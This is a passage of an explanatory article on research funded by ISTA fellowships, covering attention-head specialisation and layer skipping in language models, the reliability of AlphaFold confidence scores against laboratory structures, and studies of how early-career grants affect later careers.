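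| Images (% correct) | Whole model | Best 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads | All heads, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 54 | 85 | 25 | 97 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41 | 53 | 24 | 70 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64 | 67 | 34 | 95 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 74 | 71 | 27 | 76 |
| Average of ten datasets | 70 | 73 | 33 | 84 |

The best 5% of heads did slightly better on average than the whole model, probably because the other parts contribute information irrelevant to the task. The gain was 31 percentage points on handwritten digits. But this experiment saved no computation, because Basile and colleagues ran the whole model and then excluded most of the outputs from the sum. The selected heads still received a stream that every earlier part had contributed to.

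The method they call ResiDual works within each head. It finds the head's principal components, the directions in which its output varies most from one image to another, and makes each of them stronger or weaker. If *X* is the output, μ its average, Φ the table that converts it into principal components and λ the list of learned weights, the new output is

Φ⁻¹ diag(λ) Φ (*X* − μ).

For example, if one component of a head tracks colour and another tracks shape, a model that reads digits could reduce the first and amplify the second. With 43,000 learned weights, ResiDual raised OpenCLIP-L's average score from 70% to 92%. Adjusting only the heads, with 13,200 weights, gave 91%. A simpler method that transforms the model's final output also reached 91%, but needed 590,000 weights. ResiDual's main advantage is therefore its small size, although it also scored higher than the simpler method on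 house numbers, with 86% compared to 75%.

ResiDual adapts the model to a task by learning one set of weights for each dataset and applying it to every image in that dataset. The new project is supposed to adapt the model to each input instead.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for specialised heads in models that write text. Such a model has a direction for every word in its vocabulary, and the more the final stream points in that direction, the likelier the model is to write the word. Their method has four steps:

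1. Run the model on many examples and record one head's outputs.
2. Find the word whose direction best matches those outputs across all the examples.
3. Calculate how much of the outputs the words chosen so far can explain, and subtract that part.
4. Repeat the search on what is left, typically 50 times.

The search for heads that specialise in countries allows only the names of countries in step 2. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that these words explain. In Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, the unrestricted search found one head whose top words were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", and another that matched the names of months.

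They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, made Mistral noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions fell more slowly. The same technique also made the model less offensive. On one set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 49% of the original, compared with 68% when the heads were chosen by a simpler method and 95% when they were chosen at random. On a second set, taken from the web, the simpler method did nearly as well, cutting toxic responses to 71% of the original, compared with 66% for the heads chosen by score.

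The method also works on models that describe images. When Basile and colleagues reversed 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, colour words almost disappeared from its captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept at least 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of words about the chosen concept by more than 60%.

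These edits differ from skipping a head. If a head adds *h* to the stream, skipping it changes the stream by *h* and reversing it by 2*h*, so the damage from reversing a head may exaggerate the effect of skipping it. Head Pursuit also has to run every head, including those it reverses.

### What an ablation can show

An ablation disables or alters part of a model to see what changes. It shows that the part matters on the inputs tested, but not what the part does in general. Basile and colleagues found that reversing the heads most relevant to handwritten digits also made LLaVA much worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. If they had tested only digits, they might have concluded that these heads recognise handwriting. The same heads may do something else when the input is computer code or French.

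The result of an ablation also depends on the text and on how researchers measure importance. In *BUDDY*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) ranked the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B by how much worse the model's predictions became when each was removed. Depending on the text, layer 10 ranked anywhere from easiest to 27th easiest to remove. Layer 14 went from important to unimportant and back as the text grew from 256 to 512 tokens. The rankings also changed greatly with a different dataset or measure.

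Redundancy can hide a part's role completely. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever the score for that word is above 0.5, and two heads each add 1. Removing either head leaves a score of 1, so the answer stays the same and each head looks unnecessary. Removing both leaves 0, so the model no longer answers "Paris". A router that judges heads one at a time could wrongly treat both as unnecessary.

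An ablation can also harm performance simply because it gives later parts of the model a stream unlike any in training. To control for this, Basile and colleagues also reversed ten random sets of heads, each with the same number from each layer as the selected set. Reversing the random sets had much less effect, so the results are good evidence that the selected heads are specialised on the tested tasks.

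### Skipping whole layers

Other groups have mostly studied skipping whole layers. Zhou and colleagues trained a router that picks layers according to the input and updates its choice as the text grows. They compared it with several kinds of pruning, including ShortGPT, which removes the same layers for every input. The accuracy figures below are averages over eight multiple-choice tests with Llama 3 8B. The speeds are for a 32-layer model generating answers to a set of instructions, relative to running all its layers. The last column shows what the speed would be if time fell in proportion to the number of layers.

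| Layers left out | Accuracy, same layers for all inputs | Accuracy, chosen by input | Measured speed | Proportional speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 67.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 32 | 66.7% | 67.4% | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 8 of 32 | 60.2% | 61.2% | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 12 of 32 | 54.4% | 54.4% | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 16 of 32 | 48.0% | 48.1% | 1.64 | 2.00 |

Choosing the layers for each input improved accuracy by about one percentage point at best, which is surprisingly little given how much the importance of a layer varies. At the one setting that lowered accuracy very little, the model was only 1% faster, because running the router and sorting the data used up most of the time saved.

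Multiple-choice tests also make heavy skipping look better than it is. Random guessing would score about 35% on these eight, so a model without half its layers has lost well over half its advantage over guessing. The damage is clearer when a model has to write out a solution. In *AVERT*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested several recent methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 42.8% of them with all its layers. When it ran about 40% of its layers while writing, their own method solved 2.0%, the router of Zhou and colleagues 1.6%, and the others less than 1%. All but one of the methods involved extra training, either of the model itself or of small additions to it.

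*Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), is the closest comparison with Maiorca's project because they worked with strictly frozen models. They allowed a model to repeat layers as well as skip them. For each of many mathematics problems, they searched for sequences of layers that solved it. They found a shorter sequence that worked for 71.9% of the problems the models could already solve. They also found one for 34% of the problems the models had got wrong.

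These figures suggest that most inputs don't need the whole model. However, the search used the correct answers to recognise a successful sequence, and trying many sequences produces some lucky guesses. In a more realistic test, a small network predicted a good sequence from the question alone. Llama 3.2 3B then solved 54.6% of the easiest problems, up from 51.1%, and 26.9% of the hardest, up from 26.1%.

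The predicted sequences saved very little computation. On the easiest problems, Qwen1.5-MoE ran an average of 23.3 layers instead of 24. Li and colleagues measured a 17% reduction in time, or 62 milliseconds, but one layer takes about 13 milliseconds, so running 0.7 fewer layers explains only about 9 of the 62. Something else must explain the rest, and the true saving from skipping is probably much smaller than 17%. So far, choosing layers in a strictly frozen model looks more promising for improving accuracy than for saving energy.

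### How much skipping heads could save

Maiorca's earlier work concerns heads, and heads account for a minority of a transformer's parameters. In the standard design, the attention heads of a layer use four tables of *d* × *d* numbers, or 4*d*² parameters in all. The feed-forward block expands each list from *d* to 4*d* numbers and shrinks it again, which takes two tables of 4*d*² numbers, or 8*d*². The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Skipping half the heads therefore saves at most

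2*d*² / (4*d*² + 8*d*²) = 1/6

of this computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads share some of their tables and the feed-forward block is larger, so the layer has about 2.5*d*² attention parameters and 10.5*d*² feed-forward parameters. Skipping half the heads there saves at most 1.25/13, or about 10%.

The saving is larger for long texts, because attention heads also compare each token with all the earlier ones. After *T* tokens, this takes about 2*Td* multiplications per layer, which equals the 12*d*² for the parameters when *T* = 6*d*. With *d* = 4,096, that happens after roughly 24,600 tokens, about the length of a short book. Skipping half the heads would then save a third of all the multiplications.

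Feed-forward blocks are a better target for short texts. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026) describes a router that keeps all the attention heads running and replaces some feed-forward blocks with much smaller ones. Replacing half of the feed-forward blocks in a standard transformer would save nearly a third of the parameter computation.

The savings on real hardware are often smaller than these fractions. When a model writes text, the chip may spend more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. Companies therefore process many requests together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. Suppose 16 requests each skip a random half of the heads. The chance that all 16 skip a particular head is 1 in 65,536, so the chip still has to fetch nearly every head's parameters. The overlap would be greater for similar requests, such as those from the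 same app. Skipping also doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because any part might be necessary for the next token.

### Testing the three promises

The promise of understanding has the most evidence behind it. Head Pursuit gives heads labels that other researchers can test, and editing the labelled heads changes the output roughly as expected. But the labels are approximate. The top five words for a head that Basile and colleagues labelled "Politics" are "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". The method also depends on good word lists and can miss anything in a head's output that isn't a simple sum of word directions.

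A record of which parts ran would be useful to an auditor even if it didn't explain the model's decision. If heads that specialise in nationality ran whenever a bank's model assessed a foreign applicant, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. If those heads didn't run, the decision could still be unfair, because other heads might carry the same information. A rejected applicant would learn very little from a list of 300 active heads.

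The promise to warn of unreliable predictions has the least support. In principle, an input that needs an unusual combination of parts may be unlike the training data, and the model may be more likely to get it wrong. Disagreement between selections of parts that usually give the same answer could be another signal. Li and colleagues say that researchers should check calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), among other properties, before anyone uses Li and colleagues' method for high-stakes decisions. Maiorca's thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), describes a method he co-developed to compare the internal representations of several networks and separate real uncertainty from superficial differences between them. That method needs a group of networks, but the new project has to produce warnings from a single frozen one.

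A fair test would compare the new warning with the model's ordinary confidence score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A warning that flags 200 answers at random would catch about 60 errors. A warning that catches 150 with the same number of flags contains information, but it is useful only if the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores include fewer than 150 errors. The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of questions, because the router may fail on the same inputs as the model. Running several selections of parts to look for disagreement would use more energy, so this promise could conflict with the third.

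Lower energy use is plausible but unproven. The studies by Zheng, Zhou, Li and their colleagues measure savings in layers or time. Time is an imperfect guide to energy because a chip draws power even while it waits for data. A good measurement would count the electricity used per correct answer, including the router's share. If skipping cuts the energy per answer by 10% but reduces accuracy from 80% to 70%, the energy per correct answer rises by about 3%, from 1/0.8 = 1.25 units to 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. On current evidence, saving a few per cent without losing accuracy would be a good result for a strictly frozen model.

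### Model compression and causal AI

Dan Alistarh's group, which ISTA also named in January, has more direct ways to save energy than skipping. Its methods make a model use less energy on every input and need no router. One is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip has much less data to fetch. Simple rounding to 4 bits can make a model noticeably worse. GPTQ, which Alistarh helped to develop, rounds the parameters of a table in sequence and adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for the error so far.

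Another approach is to set many parameters to zero. SparseGPT, also from Alistarh's group, can zero half of a large language model's parameters without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. The gain in speed depends on the hardware, because many chips can skip zeros only if the zeros follow a regular pattern. Jiale Chen, a doctoral student in the group with a Google fellowship, works on making language models faster and more efficient. Compression could be combined with Maiorca's approach, since a router can also skip parts of a compressed model. But compression leaves less waste to eliminate, so the combined saving would be smaller than the sum of the two.

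Locatello's group mainly studies causal AI, which aims to learn what would happen if someone changed something, not just which things tend to occur together. Riccardo Cadei, another Google fellow, develops methods for finding causes and effects in scientific experiments. According to ISTA, he studies how mutations linked to autism affect behaviour and why some people benefit more than others from anti-poverty programs. An average can hide such differences. A program that raises household incomes by an average of €20 a month may raise every household's income by €20, or it may raise half of them by €60 and lower the rest by €20. A government would want to know which, because in the second case it could offer the program only to the households that benefit.

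The same distinction between cause and correlation applies to Maiorca's project. A head may be active on every question about countries and still have no influence on the answers. To find out, researchers have to change the head's output and run the model again, so an ablation is a small causal experiment. Locatello's group also studies how data shift over time, and a router would have to handle such shifts if people ask questions that differ from those it was trained on.

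## Comparison with laboratory measurements: when protein models are wrongly confident

Marco Pegoraro, a postdoc in Alexander Bronstein's group, works on the confidence scores of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins. ISTA lists his project as "Adversarially Robust Confidence Estimation for AI in Computational Biology". Biologists use these scores to decide which predictions to rely on, for example when looking for a place where a drug could bind to a protein. But a model can give a wrong structure a high score, and Pegoraro wants to find out why and make the scores more reliable. Valentino Maiorca's project is also meant to warn of unreliable predictions, but Pegoraro has the advantage that laboratories can measure a protein's shape, which he can use to check both the prediction and its score.

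Like the other three, Pegoraro already had links to ISTA. He spent time in Bronstein's earlier group at the Technion in Israel while a doctoral student at Sapienza University of Rome, according to GLADIA, his research group in Rome. GLADIA's *Machine Learning* paper list includes one he and Bronstein co-wrote on quantile regression, which can estimate a range of likely values instead of a single number.

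### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. It earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, as *Transforming the Landscape of Drug Innovation in AI Era* explains.

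AlphaFold 3 first compares the protein with related ones from other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other. A neural network turns this evidence into lists of numbers called embeddings. A second network then starts from random atom positions and uses the embeddings to remove the randomness step by step until a structure remains. Different random starts can lead to different structures, which AlphaFold ranks by confidence.

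The confidence scores come from a different part of the network than the structures do. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes training a simpler folding model, freezing it, and then training a small network to predict how accurate each structure was. Errors in the score can therefore arise separately from errors in the structure.

### Three confidence scores

The score for local accuracy is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test compares the distances between an atom and its neighbours in the predicted structure with the same distances in the true one. It finds the percentage of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å) and averages the four percentages, following the formula in *CONFIDE* (2025). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

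If a prediction preserves 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the distances at the four tolerances, its local accuracy is

(50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5.

This calculation requires the true structure. AlphaFold doesn't have it, so it estimates the result, and this estimate is the pLDDT. Suppose the pLDDT is 92, which would be right if the four percentages were 75, 95, 98 and 100. The true score is 77.5, so the estimate is 14.5 points too high and puts the prediction in the top band, above 90, when it belongs between 70 and 90. A chemist who trusts the top band would be working with a region where half the distances are wrong by 0.5 Å or more, and a tenth by 2 Å or more. Such errors hardly matter for recognising which family a protein belongs to, but they can ruin an attempt to fit a drug into a pocket.

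The second score, PAE (predicted aligned error), estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were aligned at another. A protein shaped like a pair of scissors could have a high pLDDT in both blades even if the angle between them was wrong, but a high PAE between the blades would indicate that the angle was unreliable. In *Label-free SERS Discrimination of Native Proline Hydroxylation at Single-molecule peptide* (2026), AlphaFold 3 gave short protein chains high pLDDT values, one above 90, but moderately high PAE. The researchers therefore treated the structure as a plausible local shape, not a definitive one.

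For complexes of several molecules, the usual score is ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well the parts fit together. It converts each predicted error *e* between two chains into

1 / (1 + (*e*/*d*₀)²)

and averages the results. The constant *d*₀ grows with the size of the complex and is about 5 Å for 200 amino acids. There, an error of 0 counts as 1, an error of 5 Å as 0.5 and an error of 15 Å as 0.1. Biologists commonly regard an ipTM above 0.8 as good and one below 0.6 as a probable failure.

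### Calibration and adversarial robustness

pLDDT is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on average, but it can still be wrong for individual amino acids. According to Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and that its correlation with the true accuracy was 0.76. That correlation accounts for only 58% of the variation in accuracy. If half of the amino acids with a score of 80 had a true accuracy of 95 and the other half 65, their average accuracy would match the score, but the score would be off by 15 points for each one.

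Calibration also depends on which proteins people test. Suppose a score is high for 90% of the protein pairs that bind and for 1% of those that don't. If half of the pairs bind, 99% of the high scores are correct. If a company screens a million designs and only 1,000 bind, it gets 900 correct high scores and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% are correct.

Adversarial robustness is a stricter requirement. A robust score stays accurate even when someone alters the input slightly or searches for inputs that mislead the model. Researchers who design new proteins can do this unintentionally, because they often have a computer change a design repeatedly to raise its ipTM and then use the same score to choose which designs to make. If some wrong structures have high scores, the search is likely to find them, however rare they are among natural proteins, and a calibration test on natural proteins would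 not reveal the problem.

### High scores compared with crystals

In X-ray crystallography, scientists send X-rays through a protein crystal and calculate a map of its electrons, which shows where the atoms are. They fit a structure to the map and deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions by AlphaFold 2, the version before AlphaFold 3, with 102 good-quality maps. They calculated the maps without the deposited structures so that mistakes in those structures couldn't bias the comparison. As a baseline, they compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

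| pLDDT | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors grow as pLDDT falls, so the scores are informative. But because 86% of the amino acids in the sample scored above 90, discarding everything below 90 would still have kept about two thirds of the serious errors (those over 2 Å).

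pLDDT estimates only local accuracy, but Terwilliger and colleagues measured these errors after laying one whole structure over the other. A correctly predicted part at a slightly wrong angle therefore counts as an error, so some of these errors aren't failures of pLDDT. Bending the predictions to remove such large-scale distortions reduced the errors in every band.

Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain, are a better test of local detail. Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the main chain of the deposited structure, which removed the effect of distortion. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains were in a different position from the deposited one, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The predictions were no better for biologically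 important amino acids. Of the 733 that the original papers discussed by name, 53 (7%) contradicted the map.

The sample was easier than many real tasks. Only 36% of the amino acids in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins have a pLDDT above 90. AlphaFold 2 also does not model drugs, metal ions and other molecules that may have been present in the crystal.

### Altering the protein

Another way to test a model is to change the protein and see whether the prediction changes as it should. *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021) did this with RoseTTAFold, a rival of AlphaFold, by searching for amino acid substitutions that are minor in evolutionary terms but change the predicted structure as much as possible. The structure moved by 0.1 to 34 Å, depending on the protein. The predictions that changed most were generally also the least accurate for the original protein (the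 correlation between robustness and error had a magnitude of 0.92), so instability was a useful warning sign. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) applied the same kind of attack to AlphaFold. Both papers assume that similar proteins have similar shapes, which is usually true, though a single mutation can sometimes change a protein a great deal.

A model can also react too little to changes in a protein, including "co-folding" models such as AlphaFold 3, which can predict a protein together with the small molecule bound to it. Suppose an enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and a researcher replaces the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid. Most of the attraction should disappear. In a second test, the researcher could fill the pocket with bulky amino acids that leave too little room for ATP. If a model still put ATP in the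 same place both times, it would probably be reproducing ATP's position in similar proteins rather than calculating the forces involved. Since a co-folding model always puts the small molecule somewhere, a biologist depends on the confidence score to learn that the molecule may not bind.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the effects of a mutation no better where its pLDDT was high, and that keeping only structures with scores of at least 90 didn't help. This is probably partly because most of a protein stays the same after a mutation. A prediction can get nearly all the local distances right, which justifies a high score, and still miss the one small shift the researcher wants to know about.

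### Steering AlphaFold with measurements

Bronstein and Paul Schanda, who studies proteins by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), have a way to correct AlphaFold when measurements exist. NMR can show which atoms are close together in a dissolved protein, where it is free to move. Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold*, describe the method, which leaves AlphaFold 3's parameters unchanged:

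1. AlphaFold 3 starts to build a group of structures, usually 16 for crystal data, from random atom positions.
2. At each step, the program calculates what an instrument would measure if the sample consisted of this group.
3. It compares the result with the real measurement and moves the atoms a little in the direction that reduces the difference. AlphaFold 3 then takes its next step.
4. At the end, the program removes structures with broken bonds or overlapping atoms and makes small physical corrections to the rest.
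5. For crystal data, it picks up to five structures that together fit the map best.

Step 2 treats the structures as a group because instruments measure averages. If two atoms are 4 Å apart half of the time and 8 Å apart the other half, their average distance is 6 Å, which never actually occurs. If the program steered each structure separately, it would push them all towards 6 Å. A group can match the average with some structures at 4 Å and others at 8 Å.

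For NMR data, the program uses upper and lower limits on the average distances. If the upper limit is 5 Å and the group's average is 6 Å, the penalty is (6 − 5)² = 1, which steering is meant to reduce. This simplifies the physics, because the real signal depends on the inverse sixth power of the distance. Close contacts therefore dominate the signal, and the atoms in the example would appear to be about 4.5 Å apart. Maddipatla and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, and the wide limits partly allow for it.

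The table shows the main gains, with averages calculated from the published results for individual proteins.

| Test | AlphaFold 3 | Steered | Deposited structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMR distance limits broken, average of nine proteins | 19.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| NMR distance limits broken, short chain 2LI3 | 29.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| NMR distance limits broken, short chain 3BBG | 33.3% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
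| Similarity to the electron map, 12 regions with two shapes (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with the measured flexibility of ubiquitin | 0.47 | 0.72 | Not reported |

The two short chains are among those that AlphaFold 3 predicted worst, so they had unusual room for improvement. The first four rows also measure how well the structures fit the same data that steered them, so some improvement there is almost automatic. Ubiquitin, a small protein that NMR specialists often use as a test case, provides better evidence because Maddipatla and colleagues steered AlphaFold 3 with distances and then compared the result with separate measurements of how much each part of the protein moves. Steering the structures individually raised the correlation only to 0.52, so most of the gain came from treating them as a group.

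The method takes minutes, while conventional NMR calculations take many hours. *Experiment-guided AlphaFold3 resolves measurement-consistent protein ensembles* (Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cryo-electron microscopy, which takes pictures of frozen molecules, and to combinations of different measurements.

### Steering AlphaFold towards a high score

Pegoraro's project seems to have grown out of the next version of this method. *Inference-time optimization for experiment-grounded protein ensemble generation* (2026), which he wrote with Maddipatla, Bronstein and five others, changes AlphaFold 3's embeddings as well as the atom positions. The program keeps the changed embeddings when it starts again from new random positions, so the improvements accumulate. On 20 proteins, the new version broke fewer NMR distance limits than the earlier one. With as little as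 10% of the distance data, its structures satisfied the limits about as well as the deposited structures did.

Pegoraro and his co-authors then replaced the measurements with AlphaFold 3's own confidence. Their program changed the embeddings to raise a score of 80% ipTM and 20% pTM, a related score for the whole complex. They tried this on seven complexes: four involving the tumour suppressor p53, two with artificial proteins from the design program BindCraft, and one natural pair.

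The score rose for all seven complexes. Changing the embeddings by about 0.01% of their total size was often enough to raise it to a level biologists would regard as high confidence. The structures often stayed as wrong as before, and some became worse, especially when AlphaFold 3 had no related proteins to compare. Several other measures of how well the parts fit together hardly changed for most of the complexes.

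A higher score did sometimes mean a better structure, but the score alone couldn't show when. In one p53 complex, the program recovered a contact that AlphaFold 3 had missed. In another, it consistently chose the binding position that NMR supports, while AlphaFold 3 alone had scored a different position higher. For one of the artificial proteins, with no related proteins to compare, agreement with the true pattern of helices and strands rose from 27% to 59%, but the overall shape was still wrong.

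Seven complexes are too few to estimate how often this happens. The experiment also altered numbers inside the model, and the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real protein. A protein designer can change only the amino acids, which might make the score harder to inflate. But programs like BindCraft also use the score's gradient through the model to change a design, so they could inflate the score in the same way. Estimating the risk fairly would require making many high-scoring designs in the laboratory and counting how many fail.

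### Limits of the laboratory standard

All these comparisons treat laboratory structures as the truth, which is only partly right. Crystal structures make up about 85% of the Protein Data Bank, according to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026). A crystal holds trillions of copies of a protein in a regular grid, often at very low temperature, and the electron density map shows their average. Parts that move appear blurred, and crystallographers often leave them out or model them in only one shape.

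In two crystal structures of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the sequences differ by a single amino acid, but three loops have clearly different shapes. AlphaFold 3 predicts practically the same structure for both. It gets one loop wrong for both crystals, and each of the other two right for one crystal and wrong for the other. If a predicted loop has a local accuracy of 95 against one crystal and 65 against the other, there is no single correct pLDDT for it. A score of 80 would be a reasonable average, but it would hide that the loop can take two shapes.

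AlphaFold 3 is also weak on proteins that can switch between two quite different folds. The review *AlphaFold3: An Overview of Applications and Performance Insights* reports a test in which the model made more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins and found the alternative fold for only seven of the proteins. Even these successes may often reflect memorization, because the structures were in the training data. Flexible complexes cause similar problems. In *Characterization of flexible RNA binding by tandem RNA recognition motifs*, about 38% of the AlphaFold 3 predictions for one piece of RNA missed at least one of the two contacts that hold it to the protein.

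A confidence score can look more reliable than it is when the test protein closely resembles one in the training data. Both the structure and the score are then likely to be good, so the test is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues used structures from December 2021 to May 2022, which are newer than AlphaFold 2's training data, but that data may have included older relatives of those proteins. AlphaFold 3 recovered the missing contact in the p53 complex, but that structure has been public since the 1990s, so the program had probably trained on it.

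Measurements of moving proteins have errors too. One deposited NMR structure in the 2025 study breaks 31% of the distance limits from its own experiment. Bronstein hopes to use experiment-guided AlphaFold to clean up the whole Protein Data Bank within a couple of years, and the group wants to retrain the model on the results. This could give Pegoraro a better standard for his scores. But where the measurements are weak, AlphaFold 3 largely determines the shape, so some of its errors could end up in the data researchers use to judge it.

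### Making the scores harder to fool

A good confidence score can make an imperfect model useful. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that AlphaFold 3 can be reliable even though it sometimes invents structures, because other parts of the process catch the errors. For C1q, an immune system protein, low confidence scores gave researchers clear warning that AlphaFold 3's structure might be wrong. *A Collagen Triple Helix without the Superhelical Twist* reports that the structure disagreed strongly with the one from cryo-electron microscopy, and that its pLDDT and ipTM were both below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

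ISTA hasn't described how Pegoraro will make such warnings more dependable. He could train the confidence network on wrong structures that received inflated scores, paired with their true accuracy. He could also alter the input slightly many times and lower the score if the prediction is unstable. The RoseTTAFold experiment suggests this could work. Or he could build on his work on quantile regression and replace a single score, such as 80, with a range, such as 60 to 95. If the range were wide, a biologist would know to measure the structure before relying on it.

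A less sensitive score can miss changes that matter. It should stay the same after a meaningless 0.01% change in the embeddings but shift when a mutation destroys a binding site. A score that hardly ever changed would pass the first test and fail the second, so Pegoraro will need both kinds of test. He will also have to attack the new score directly, because a method that resists attacks on ipTM may have weak points of its own, and protein designers would find them as soon as they started to optimise the new score.

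For a drug company, the most useful measure would be the number of successful experiments. If the company can afford to make 100 designs, and 10 of the top 100 ranked by ipTM bind, ranking the same pool by a better score should put more than 10 binders in the top 100. In early December 2026, ISTA's list of publications from Bronstein's group included no paper on robust confidence scores, but the list may be incomplete because it also lacked the 2026 paper on inflated ipTM.

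## What studies of research funding suggest the gift can achieve

The four projects are too new to judge by their results, but studies of earlier grants give some idea of what to expect. Most of these studies suggest that early-career funding helps researchers win more funding later. The evidence that it makes researchers more productive is weaker.

### Comparing winners with near-winners

Grant winners usually publish more than rejected applicants. This doesn't show that grants work, because funders try to pick people who would have published more anyway. A better comparison uses only the applicants close to the funding cutoff. Suppose a funder ranks 100 applicants and has money for 20. The applicants in 1st and 100th place probably differ a lot, but luck may decide who comes 20th and 21st. If the people just above the cutoff do better in later years than the people just below it, and this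 happens across many competitions, the grant is probably the reason. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. It measures the effect only near the cutoff, so the strongest applicants may gain more or less than those near it.

Jacob and Lefgren used this method in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011) to study all applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship raised the number of papers a typical applicant published over the next five years from about five to about six, or by 20%.

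*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found no such gain in the Netherlands. It studied a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates and compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who did not win.

| Later career | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
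| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received over twice as much in later grants as the others, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original €250,000. But they showed no advantage in publications or citations. The grant seems to have affected who got funded and promoted, but not how much they published. Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

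Part of the winners' later success came from applying more often. If their applications had succeeded at the non-winners' rate of 25% (10 out of 40), about 15% of the winners would have won a mid-career grant. Extra applications therefore account for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or about 8 if the calculation uses the winners' own success rate of 44%. The rest of the gap may exist because the first grant impressed reviewers or gave winners more time to write a good proposal.

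The Dutch effect may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the analysis with six funders in Europe and North America and found that 20% of narrow winners later got another grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. At the Austrian Science Fund the figures were 19% and 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same study tested an earlier claim that narrow losers who apply again later write better-cited papers than the winners. One of its reviewers pointed out that this result seemed to come from the Austrian fund alone. It is most likely a selection effect, since rejected researchers may apply again only if their recent papers have done well.

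*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of UK Medical Research Council awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists. It weighted the two groups to match in age, publication record, earlier income and other characteristics. This is less convincing than using a cut-off because the groups may still differ in unrecorded ways. The awards raised later research income but had no clear effect on publications or citations overall.

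Women who won received more citations than women who didn't, while men showed no such difference. Judging by the published estimates, a gap this large between the sexes would arise by chance roughly one time in twelve. If the gap is real, the support that came with the money may partly explain it. Fourteen of the 24 women interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award, and women praised the protected time and the leave policies. ISTA has not said whether its awards include similar support.

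*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grants for young medical researchers didn't increase their publications or citations. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* found that, among people who applied to the NIH between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of later winning the NIH's standard grant for independent researchers by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

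### From those fellowships to ISTA

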